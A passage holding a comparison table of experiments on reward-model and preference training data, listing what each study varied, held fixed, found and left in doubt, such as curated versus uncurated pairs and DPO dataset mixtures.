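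The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed | Result | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, trait data | 5% of the training mix | Starting model, compute | 44 of 53 evaluations improved, by 9.1 points on average overall | More refusals; gains may vary between training runs |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, reward control | Trait or generic helpfulness reward | Conversations, compute | 7 of 10 significant gains with trait rewards, none with generic ones | Trait criteria were also specific to each conversation |
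| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, curation | Curated or uncurated pairs | Data sources, training method | 12 million uncurated pairs added nothing; curated pairs kept helping | Strong language models supplied many labels |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators | Notes and tools | Annotators, similar sets of pairs | Gains of 0.4, 1.1 and 3.2 points | Sets differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand |
| Driss and colleagues | Weight of each comparison | Comparisons and labels | Test loss fell from 0.6631 to 0.5572 | Mostly one small reward model; no trained policy |
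| He and colleagues | Labels, prompts and response pairs in turn | Number of pairs, DPO settings | +5.3 points with 14,000 pairs | Settings chosen on the same benchmarks |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Dataset | Models, DPO settings | A mixture 30% smaller beat the best single dataset | Mixture adjusted after seeing benchmark results |
| Shen and colleagues | Dataset size, label noise, contrast | Models, training method | 10,000 relevant pairs beat 140,000 others | Datasets differ in much besides relevance |
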